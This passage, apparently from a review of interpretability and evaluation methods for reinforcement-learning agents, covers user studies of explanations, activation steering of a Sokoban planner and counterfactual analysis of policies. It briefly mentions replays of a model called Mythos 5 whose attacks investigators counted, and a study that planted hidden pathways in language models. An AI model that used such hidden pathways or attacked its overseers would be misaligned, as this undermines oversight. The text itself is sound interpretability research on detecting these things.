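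A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), looked at how people explain an agent's behaviour. Across 240 explanations, the 30 participants mostly mentioned a future action that the current one makes possible, such as training soldiers in order to attack. The researchers added these future actions to the program's answers. In a study of 90 people, the new explanations led to better results than two older kinds.

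The three Pacman agents had rewards that favored different things: eating ghosts, eating power pills and staying alive. Participants tried to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent and could score up to 3 points. They averaged 0.8 without explanations, 1.18 with images from the earlier method and 1.65 with images from the newer one. The group that saw the newer method's images did significantly better than both others but still misjudged nearly half of the agents.

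Gajcin and Dusparic found a smaller difference. Participants who saw reachable states predicted 76% of the agent's actions, against 71% for those who saw images from the other method. The difference is statistically significant, but the study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either method helped.

Frost and colleagues showed people an agent that usually succeeded from its normal starting room but failed from another. Participants then tried to pick the agent's real behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three videos. Those who had seen random runs were right 4% of the time, those who had seen critical states 15%, and those who had seen more varied videos 36%. Guessing would give 33%, so the varied videos apparently kept people from being misled but didn't teach them much. The two groups that did worse than chance had seen the agent start only from its normal room,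 and one of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded. In a separate task, all three groups did about equally well at predicting whether the agent would succeed, scoring 63% to 69%.

In the driving study, participants judged 31% of the agents' preferences correctly with summary videos alone, 42% with the alternative outcomes, 45% with the reward charts, and 64% with both the outcomes and the charts. A second study gave a similar result. The questions seem to have asked which of two rewards the agent preferred. If so, guessing would score 50%, and participants did better than that only when they had both the outcomes and the charts.

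The driving study also exposed a problem with choosing moments by the gap between Q-values, as some decision rankings do. The agent tended to return to its original path right after the forced action, so the two videos looked almost identical. Amitai and colleagues instead chose moments where the two paths ended in states with very different values. They suggest forcing several actions in a row in future versions.

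### Finding a fault and choosing the better agent

The clearest success came from Space Invaders, where Olson and colleagues compared a normally trained agent with one that could not see the player's own ship. The two scored almost equally well, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching. The share of participants who identified the faulty agent rose from 57% before they saw the generated images to 90% afterwards, and the share who also identified what was wrong rose from 0% to 60%. Among people who instead saw the most similar real game images, the share who identified the faulty agent fell from 63% to 47%, though this fall could be due to chance.

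These are the same kind of images that usually failed to change the agent's action. Huber and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: the method leaves objects unchanged if they don't influence the agent, so the ship never moved in the faulty agent's images. People could notice this even if the rest of the image was wrong. The result is good evidence that the images can reveal an ignored object, but it doesn't show much about whether they explain individual actions correctly.

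Choosing between two working agents was harder. In the Pacman study, participants had to say which agent would score more points and which would survive longer. Neither kind of image helped them. In the grid game, participants had to choose between an agent that saved costs and one that saved time. They were right 53% of the time with reachable states and 59% with the other explanations. The difference is not significant, and guessing would give 50%.

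One reason is that a user has to understand the task as well as the agent. Huber and colleagues point out that people often expect the Pacman agent that survives longest to score the most points, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts. So a user may understand both agents' strategies and still choose the wrong agent.

### Liking an explanation

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In the second driving study, participants did best with the combined explanation, but 53% ranked it last and one participant called it too confusing. Fifty-seven percent liked the alternative outcomes alone best, although participants did worst with them.

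The Pacman participants who saw no explanations rated their satisfaction at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for those who saw images from the earlier method. Huber and colleagues report that their own images did not increase satisfaction either. Their one-sided test for an increase gave a p-value of 0.996, which suggests that satisfaction was probably lower. Some participants complained about visual errors in the images.

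Other results were more favourable. In StarCraft II, people rated causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the simpler ones, but did not trust the agent significantly more. In the grid game, people found reachable states more useful and detailed, but not more trustworthy. An explanation can succeed without increasing trust, since a good explanation of a bad agent should reduce it. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that their StarCraft II agent may not have deserved more trust.

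All of these experiments used games or simple simulations, and most participants were members of the public with little knowledge of AI. Frost and colleagues suggest testing developers instead, who could take time to learn how to use the explanations and what behaviour to expect. Developers might do better on the same tasks, but they would also work with policies and environments far more complicated than a four-room maze.

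## Intervening on the network inside a policy

Two policies can choose the same actions for different internal reasons. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, one policy might work out a route for each box before it moves. Another might rely on many rules of thumb that usually lead to the same moves. Changing the surroundings can sometimes distinguish such policies, as pushing an agent to the opposite wall distinguished memory from wall-following. But moving a wall or a box changes the plan along with everything else the network computes from the board, so the analyst can't vary the plan alone.

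Intervening on the network's activations avoids this problem. An activation is the number that one unit of the network outputs for the current input. The analyst overwrites some activations partway through the computation and lets the rest of the network run. Because the input stays the same, any change in the action comes from the overwritten activations. In the replays of Mythos 5, investigators could edit the model's notes and count its attacks, but they could not set the belief in between. Editing activations can set such an intermediate variable if the analyst knows which activations represent it.

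### Reading a plan from the activations

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used such edits to test whether a Sokoban agent plans. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in search procedure or model of the game, but it solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before its first move, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

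The agent's network has three main layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the 8-by-8 board. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these activations. One probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, or "never" if it won't. Another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The labels come from what the agent went on to do in 3,000 recorded runs.

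From the 32 activations g at a square, the probe computes a score for each answer k (up, down, left, right or never) and picks the highest:

score(k) = wₖ · g

Here wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. The probe has only 160 weights, probably too few to solve the puzzle on its own, and similar probes that received the board instead of the activations did far worse. The activations therefore contain easily readable information about the network's future moves. This is only an association, because the activations might reflect the future moves without influencing them.

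### Writing in a different plan

To test for influence, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations:

g′ = g + αwₖ

This raises the score for answer k by α times the squared length of wₖ. In the main experiments, the strength α was 1.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent to walk to the boxes or for it to push one of the boxes to a target. Without the edit, the agent takes the short route. The edit writes "never" into the squares of the short route at every step, and writes a direction into the first square of the long route until the agent has set off along it. An edit succeeds only if the agent then solves the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

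| Layer edited | Walking route, probe weights | Walking route, random weights | Box route, probe weights | Box route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 56% success rate for box routes is less impressive given that random edits to the same layer achieve 31.5%. The random results also varied widely between sets of weights. Perhaps any disturbance on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Consistent with this, leaving out the "never" edits reduced success, much more for walking routes than for box routes. The third-layer box edits are therefore the best evidence that the agent follows a plan the analyst has written in. Each set of 200 levels consists of 25 designs in eight orientations, so the levels are also less varied than their number suggests.

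A further experiment used levels that the agent normally fails because it pushes a nearby box straight onto a target, blocking a corridor that leads to another box. Without edits or extra waiting time, it solved none of 200 such levels. Writing into the network a step into the corridor, or a push that moves the first box out of the way, let the agent solve levels it would otherwise fail. Damage to the network is a less plausible explanation for this improvement than for a change from a good route to a worse one. In the second layer, however, the walking edit succeeded often, while the box edit did no better than a random one. A failed edit may therefore mean that the analyst chose the wrong layer, not that the agent has no plan.

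### Choosing the strength

If the strength α is too small, the edit barely changes the stored plan and the agent behaves as usual. If α is too large, the edit pushes the activations outside their range in normal play and succeeds less often. Bush and colleagues found that editing more squares along the long route helped when α was low and did harm when it was high.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a more careful edit on a similar agent. For activations h and probe weights p, they set

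h′ = h + max(0, α − p · h) × p/‖p‖²

Here α is a target for the probe's score, and the formula makes the smallest change to the activations that reaches it. If the score already meets the target, the activations stay unchanged. Even so, high values of α made the agent act at random.

An analyst who tries many strengths and reports the best one on the same levels will overstate the effect. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), which steers a gridworld policy between two routes, therefore chooses the strength on separate validation data. Bush and colleagues avoid the problem in their main Sokoban results because they didn't tune the strength, α.

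### Harder levels and a closer look at the network

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits on difficult levels instead of purpose-built ones. The box probe's edits changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. The probe for the agent's own movements predicted them fairly well, but its edits succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases by the same two measures. When the editing stopped, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

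In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that probes aren't necessary for this network. A channel is a grid of activations with one value for each square of the board. By inspecting all 96 channels, they found 59 that store planned routes. In one of these, a high value on a square means a box there will go right. Erasing what the 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

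| Edited representation | Share of cases in which some alternative action succeeded |
|---|---|
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Channels for the next action only | 98.9% to 99.7% |

The 2025 paper concludes that the probes had found a predictive representation, not a causal one, because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That conclusion fits the agent-movement probe but is too strong for the box probe, whose score is less than four percentage points below the channels' score. The low scores for agent movement also have a simpler partial explanation. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

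The last row of the table shows why ranking representations by such scores can mislead. Those channels hold the agent's next action but not a longer plan, so overwriting them unsurprisingly changes that action.

Being able to control a plan does not establish how the network produces it. Bush and colleagues think that the agent searches forward from boxes and backward from targets, and evaluates the routes it finds. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent assigns values to competing plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this result. Their later study found a mechanism in the network's weights that extends routes in both directions and suppresses the weaker of two conflicting routes.

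### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that had learned to reach a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels seemed to track the cheese. To check this, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

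Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this control by the average probability per step of following the direct path to the chosen square. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, the agent has only about a 1% chance of following a ten-step path without deviating, so the edit influences its route but does not reliably determine it.

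Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits. The network must therefore also respond to the cheese in ways that bypass the 11 channels or that the edits failed to reproduce. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the same difference had no effect.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

A successful edit shows that a representation can control behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the network normally uses the representation this way, because the edit may create a state that never otherwise occurs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second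 from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. But the unusual state may activate a hidden pathway, which produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network never normally uses.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The added units are inactive on all the test prompts and activate only when an edit pushes the activations out of their normal range. Liu and Chen switched these units off to find out which edits depended on them. In one task, the model continues a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". When edits were trained to change the answer while easily detectable pathways were present, 81% to 100% of the successful edits worked mainly through those pathways. The distance between edited and natural activations did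 not distinguish these edits from the others.

A better test restricted later units to their normal ranges and checked whether the effect disappeared, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. The test flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful edits on a grammar task when the edits had to avoid the directions known to carry the real signal.

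The Sokoban edits are probably less exposed to this problem, because Bush and colleagues trained their weights to predict moves rather than to change them, so the training didn't reward finding a hidden pathway. But the high success rates alone don't rule one out, and the same range test could be applied to the agent's later layers.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if all edits work through normal pathways, the explanation they support may not be identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be computed as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

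Eighty-five circuits, meaning parts of the network, each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that had learned several functions at once had fewer, so these results are hard to extrapolate to a game-playing policy.

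*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one language task, such mappings perfectly matched an algorithm to randomly initialised models that couldn't do the task. Simple linear mappings, like the Sokoban probes, avoid this result, but only by assuming that the network stores information linearly.

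One reply is that an explanation often doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it can be good enough if it predicts behaviour and lets an analyst control it. That standard is reasonable for redirecting the maze agent, but not for determining whether the agent has a second way of finding cheese.

Another reply is that different circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits looked different but worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits obtained with different defensible choices of method were not interchangeable. The results are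 compatible because the first study varied the inputs and the second varied the analysis. Together they suggest that an analyst should repeat the search with other methods before treating a circuit as the mechanism.

The extent of the problem also varies within a model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

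More interventions can sometimes distinguish between explanations. If either of two pathways is enough to produce a behaviour, as either key was enough to open the door in the earlier example, a circuit containing just one of them will pass the usual tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components makes the explanation identifiable in that case.

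A new kind of intervention can also test an explanation. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues had identified weights that extend a stored route square by square. If the weights do this, strengthening them should help the network maintain longer routes. When the researchers multiplied the weights by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. One level is weak evidence, but there would be no reason to expect this result if the weights had some other role.

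## Comparing policies that earn the same reward

People usually choose between trained policies by running each one many times and comparing the average returns. This weights each situation by how often it comes up. If a situation arises in a fraction ε of runs, and one policy earns Δ more than the other there, the averages differ by only ε × Δ. A policy that fails disastrously once in 100,000 runs therefore looks much like one that never fails. If the situation never arises, ε is zero, and more runs won't distinguish the two policies.

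### Differences that ordinary runs rarely show

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 versions of a policy that keeps a simulated humanoid standing, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the tests could not rank those 36. A fully trained version typically fell once in 110,000 runs, so a 95% chance of seeing even one fall would have required over 300,000 runs, more than training itself took.

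They then used data from earlier, weaker versions to train a network that predicts which starting positions lead to falls. They tested mostly from those positions and gave less weight to results from positions they had oversampled more. This selected a policy more than three times as robust as the one random testing would select. Analysts use similar weights to evaluate a new policy on logged runs.

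Because of the weights, the estimate still describes the failure rate in ordinary runs. For the same reason, the method can't reveal a flaw that appears only in situations ordinary runs never contain, such as the mazes that exposed the agent following grass and sand. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the general problem that several objectives can lead to similar behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The analyst has to change the environment to tell such policies apart.

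### The ranking depends on the interventions

Once the analyst has chosen a list of changes, a natural score for a policy π is a weighted average of its returns:

score(π) = Σ wᵢ × E[return | do(change i), do(π)]

The weights wᵢ add up to 1. They don't come from ordinary runs, and they can determine the result of the comparison. Suppose two delivery robots each deliver 98% of their parcels in ordinary runs. An analyst tests each robot with its usual door blocked and with the lights dimmed.

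| Parcels delivered | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 98% | 98% |
| Door blocked | 90% | 60% |
| Lights dimmed | 40% | 80% |
| Average with equal weights | 65% | 70% |
| Average with 80% of the weight on the blocked door | 80% | 64% |

Robot B wins with equal weights, but robot A wins if the blocked door gets more than four sevenths of the weight. Even if every test gets equal weight, the ranking still depends on which tests the analyst runs. If the analyst blocks three different doors, with similar results, and dims the lights once, the door tests get 75% of the weight and robot A wins.

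The best source of weights is an estimate of how often each change will happen where the robots will work. Without one, an evaluator could compare each robot's worst result, which favours robot B, or report each result separately. Weights don't matter if one policy does better under every change on the list, but adding another change could still reverse the order.

A change may also make the task harder, so a lower score doesn't always reveal a flaw. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore mostly uses changes that make Atari games easier. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can locate the ball by watching the paddle. One variation freezes the opponent after it returns the ball. A player who watches the ball should find this no harder, but agents that rely on the paddle play worse.

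About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it, as a check that the changes were fair. People's scores rose in 13 of the games. The scores of agents trained with an algorithm called IMPALA fell by more than half in 10 of them.

In a larger comparison across 17 games, every type of agent lost performance. IMPALA agents stood out by remaining above the level of expert humans on average. SCoBots, which apply decision trees to the objects on the screen, had the smallest drop, at 20%. The robustness ranking therefore depends on whether the analyst compares the remaining scores or the shares lost. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that their game variations share no common scale of difficulty, which makes the drops hard to interpret.

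### How much agents from one training procedure differ

Two agents trained the same way with different random seeds may earn the same reward but act differently. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) measures this variation. A training procedure is interventionally robust to the degree that the agents it produces choose the same actions after an intervention on the game.

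For N agents in one altered state, the measure is

R = 1 − JSD / log₂ N

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the agents' averaged action probabilities minus the average of their separate entropies. With ten agents, JSD is 0 and R is 1 if they all pick the same action, and R is 0 if each picks a different one. If five go left and five go right, JSD is 1 bit and R is 1 − 1/3.32, or 0.70, so R can be fairly high even when the agents are evenly split.

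Avery and colleagues tested eight training algorithms. DQN, DDQN, C51, Rainbow, VQN and VSARSA learn Q-values, while A2C and PPO adjust the action probabilities directly. For each algorithm and game, they trained eleven agents. They took 30 states from one agent's run and compared the other ten agents' actions in those states. They used 70 interventions in Amidar, 39 in Breakout and 88 in Space Invaders, such as removing an enemy, moving the shields or changing the paddle's width.

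The table gives the average R in altered states after 10 million frames of training. The last row is a benchmark calculated from the formula for ten copies of a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random.

| Algorithm | Amidar | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| PPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| DQN | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| DDQN | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| C51 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
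| Rainbow | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| VQN | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| VSARSA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Ten copies of a random policy | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Identical agents should score 1, whatever their policy. The benchmark is much lower because of how the published procedure handles policies that act randomly. It draws one action from each of the ten agents, computes R from those actions, and averages over 30 draws, so it counts each agent's own randomness as disagreement between agents. After only 50,000 frames, A2C agents scored 0.47 in Breakout and 0.35 in Space Invaders, the same as copies of one random policy would score. A low R for A2C or PPO is therefore weak evidence that the agents learned different strategies.

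Greater agreement between agents did not mean better play. VQN and VSARSA agents agreed most but performed worst. DQN, DDQN and C51 agents had an R of almost exactly 1 after 50,000 frames because they were still repeating a single default action. In Space Invaders, C51, DQN and DDQN agents played best but ended with an R below 0.5, while Rainbow agents agreed more often and also played fairly well.

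Interventions did not always make agents disagree more. In Amidar, DQN agents scored 0.33 in the original states and 0.58 in the altered ones. These averages also depend on which interventions are included. Of the 70 in Amidar, 57 add or remove one board tile, and only four move the agent's starting position.

R describes a training procedure, not the quality of a single policy. A single policy has no R, and ten identical bad policies that always take the same action would score 1. R helps analysts judge whether an explanation will still hold after retraining. If one driving agent stops because of a stop sign, but retrained versions drive on or turn right, the explanation applies only to the agent the analyst tested.

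### Where two policies part ways

R also gives every sampled state equal weight, including states where the choice of action makes no difference. An analyst can instead compare policies in the states where decisions matter most. Pouget and colleagues did this with their strong and weak CartPole policies, which agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of the stronger policy's ranking, compared with 64% overall.

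Two policies choosing at random between CartPole's two actions would agree half the time, so 64% is not much agreement. The policies disagreed greatly in the 10% of states that came up most often, so a state's frequency is a poor guide to whether a weak policy resembles a strong one there.

Pouget and colleagues conclude that the two policies differ mostly in the lower-ranked states. This is true of the number of disagreements, but may not be true of the lost reward. One wrong push at a bad moment can topple the pole, so the 20% disagreement in important states might explain most of the gap in reward. An analyst could test this by giving the weaker policy the stronger one's actions in those states alone and measuring how much its score improves.

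Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, search for the distinguishing states automatically. Their Deep State Identifier needs only videos of runs, without the actions. To compare two policies, one network learns to tell which policy produced a video. A second network gives every frame a weight between 0 and 1, and its training has three aims:

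- The frames with high weights should be enough for the first network to identify the policy.
- The total weight should be small.
- The remaining frames should be useless for identifying the policy.

One experiment applied this method to two policies that fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. Both earn a high return, but one always enters a wrong room after picking up the key. The second network gave its highest weights to the frames inside that room.

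This finding is an association, because nobody changed what either agent did. The method finds frames that show which policy is acting, and a harmless habit, such as walking along the left wall, could show this just as well. The frames in the wrong room also come after the decision to enter it. Forcing the agent to walk past the door and counting the steps saved would show how many steps that decision adds.

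Liu and colleagues did run interventions in Pong, where they trained the first network to predict the return instead. They disturbed an agent's actions in the 30 states with the highest weights. When the method had learned from one policy's videos and the attacked agent had a different network design, this cut the win rate by 40 points, less than the 50 points from disturbing 30 random states. When the method had learned from several policies, the win rate fell by 77 points. The states that matter for one policy can therefore be a poor guide to those that matter for another, so judging both CartPole policies by the stronger one's ranking may mislead.

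### The smallest change that reaches a target

Another approach compares a policy with an altered version of itself. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, ask what least change would raise or lower a policy's average return to a chosen level. Their method, COUNTERPOL, starts from the original policy π₀ and looks for the policy π that minimises

|J(π) − R_target| + k × D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

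Here J(π) is the expected return of π, so the first term is the distance from the target return. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The constant k sets the weight of a change in policy relative to missing the target.

The method reliably came close to its targets. Starting with a CartPole policy that scored 500, it produced policies that scored about 56, 246 and 452 for targets of 50, 250 and 450. In a moon-landing game, the original policy earned about 50 and tended to land near the right-hand flag. The version with a target of 100 descended more evenly and landed between the flags, while the version with a target of 0 fell fast and landed outside them.

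Several policies can reach a target reward while being equally far from the original policy. Suppose an agent has to steer around a rock by going left twice or right twice, and sees the same image both times. If it goes left with probability p each time, it succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)². The original policy has p = 0.5 and succeeds half the time. Setting p to either 0.9 or 0.1 raises the success rate to 0.82. Both changes are the same size, but one makes the agent go left more often and the other makes it go right more often. Averaging the two new policies gives back the original, which misses the target.

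COUNTERPOL's measure of change creates further ties. It averages the divergence over the states that the altered policy visits, so changes in other states don't count. Yet an intervention might show that two policies differ in these unvisited states. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each case with three random seeds but report only the returns and the number of updates, so readers can't tell whether the three resulting policies behaved alike.

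The method may not find the smallest change to π₀. The divergence term can hold the policy too close to π₀ to reach the target, so the method periodically replaces π₀ with the current policy and then penalises only the distance from the latest replacement. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if the target is the highest possible return, this procedure is equivalent to a standard family of training algorithms that limit the size of each update. In that case, the policy offered as an explanation is the one that further training would produce.

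A target return also doesn't specify which behaviour should change. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) uses a driving simulator that subtracts 1 from the reward for a collision and adds up to 0.4 per step for speed. Three steps at full speed outweigh the collision penalty, ignoring the rewards lost after a crash. A fast, reckless policy could therefore earn the same return as a slow, careful one.

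They propose replacing J(π) in the COUNTERPOL objective with a measure m(π) of a named behaviour, and the target return with a target level of that behaviour. For collisions, they picked six situations in which moving left, moving right or speeding up had led to a crash two steps later. Their measure is the average probability that a policy takes the dangerous action in these situations. They can calculate it from the policy's action probabilities alone, without running the simulator.

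Rachum and colleagues have not implemented this version of COUNTERPOL and warn that it too may have several equally small answers. A policy could also lower the measure by changing its actions in those six situations while crashing just as often elsewhere.

The result of comparing two policies by such a measure depends on the chosen situations, much as the robots' ranking depended on the chosen tests. For example, if a measure of overtaking uses situations in which the next car is 20 metres ahead, a policy that waits until the gap is 10 metres may score low even though it overtakes just as often. If a policy never reaches the chosen situations, its action probabilities there may be arbitrary.

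## Asking what would have happened when a run cannot be repeated

Analysts compare policies by running them many times, but some questions are about a single run that nobody can repeat. A doctor may want to know whether a patient who died would have lived on another treatment. Treating more patients shows how often each treatment works, but not what the other treatment would have done for this patient.

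### Why the data leave the answer open

Suppose an agent can take action A or action B, and each succeeds half the time. The agent took A and failed. Would B have succeeded?

On any one occasion, the environment's noise determines what each action would lead to. Let x be the share of occasions on which A fails and B would succeed. The two success rates then determine the other shares:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
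|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 0.5 − x | x |
| A fails | x | 0.5 − x |

A fails half the time, so given that A failed, the probability that B would have succeeded is x/0.5, or 2x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 0.5, this probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

If x is 0, the actions always succeed or fail together, as if both depended on the same coin toss. If x is 0.5, exactly one of them succeeds each time, as when a prize lies behind one of two doors. An analyst could try each action a million times without learning x, because each occasion reveals the result of only one action. The counterfactual is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the available data are consistent with more than one answer.

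The data do sometimes narrow the range. Let P be the probability of the outcome that occurred, and q the probability, under the other action, of the outcome the analyst is asking about. These two events can coincide on at most a share min(P, q) of occasions, and on at least P + q − 1 if that is positive. Dividing by P gives the limits:

lowest = max(0, P + q − 1)/P  and  highest = min(P, q)/P

For the decision beside the lava in the corridor, the results are:

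| What happened | Other action | Chance of getting past, threshold equation | Chance of getting past, any compatible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, got past | Sideways | 0.11 | 0 to 0.11 |
| Forward, fell in | Sideways | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Sideways, fell in | Forward | 0.89 | 0.89 to 1 |
| Sideways, got past | Forward | 1 | 0 to 1 |

The range is narrow after a likely outcome and wide after a surprising one. This is a problem because people mostly ask such questions about surprising failures. The earlier conclusion that no other action would have saved the unlucky run came entirely from the threshold equation, since the success rates alone are compatible with any answer.

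### Assuming a model that gives one answer

Oberst and Sontag deal with this by assuming a particular form for the equations. They first show how arbitrary the choice of form can be. Suppose four next states have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action the agent took, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under an alternative. As before, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the state whose piece of that interval contains it.

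The agent reached state 2, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the program lists the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number under the alternative action gives state 3. If it lists state 4 before state 3, the same number gives state 4. Both programs give the right probabilities for both actions, so no experiment could tell them apart.

State 3 is an odd answer, because the alternative action makes state 3 less likely than before and leaves state 2 just as likely. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of state i under the action taken and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. If the agent reached state i, the alternative could not have led to a different state j when

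p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ

The outcome can change only to a state whose probability is multiplied by a larger factor than the observed state's. The factors are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the alternative would have led to state 2 or state 4.

With two actions and two outcomes, stability implies that the action with the higher success rate never fails on an occasion when the other would have succeeded. This is enough to identify the answer, and it gives the threshold equation's results. With more outcomes, stability can leave a range, so Oberst and Sontag use a specific model that satisfies it, the Gumbel-max model:

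S′ = the state j with the largest value of log P(j | s, a) + Gⱼ

Each Gⱼ is an independent random bonus, computed as −log(−log uⱼ) from a number uⱼ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These bonuses follow the Gumbel distribution, so each state is selected with exactly its transition probability. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst draws many sets of bonuses, keeps those that select the observed state under the original action, and checks which state each set selects under the alternative action. Because the bonuses stay the same, another state can replace the observed one only if its log-probability rises by more than the observed state's, as stability requires.

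Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish this model from any other with the same probabilities. Stability can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors with equal success rates, and the agent opens the wrong one. The other door would certainly have won, but stability implies that it would have lost too, because the success rates are equal.

### Using counterfactuals to find a bad treatment policy

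Oberst and Sontag demonstrate the method on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracks four vital signs and offers three treatments. The reward is −1 if the patient dies and 1 if the patient leaves hospital.

They generated 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and learned a decision process from the remaining data. They then trained a new policy on that process. Over 100 repetitions, the original policy earned an average reward of 0.31. The new policy averaged −0.27, although the learned process had predicted 0.81.

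The counterfactual estimate was about as optimistic, as expected, since it used the same learned process. But it could show which patients the optimism came from. For each patient, Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual runs under the new policy and took the most common outcome. For about a tenth of the 1,000 patients, the model predicted survival when the patient had actually died.

A closer look at one such patient showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned process had no information about glucose. In its data, patients usually went home once the other three vital signs were normal and treatment stopped, so it predicted a quick recovery.

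The predicted survival was therefore unreliable, but it led the analysts to a dangerous flaw. This supports using counterfactual runs to choose cases for review. It doesn't show that the Gumbel-max model gives accurate answers, because the flaw was in the learned transition probabilities. Even with the glucose and diabetes data revealed, the predicted reward was still too high, at 0.58 compared with a true reward of −0.19. Too little data may be part of the reason, since the full process has 1,440 states.

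### Changing only a few actions

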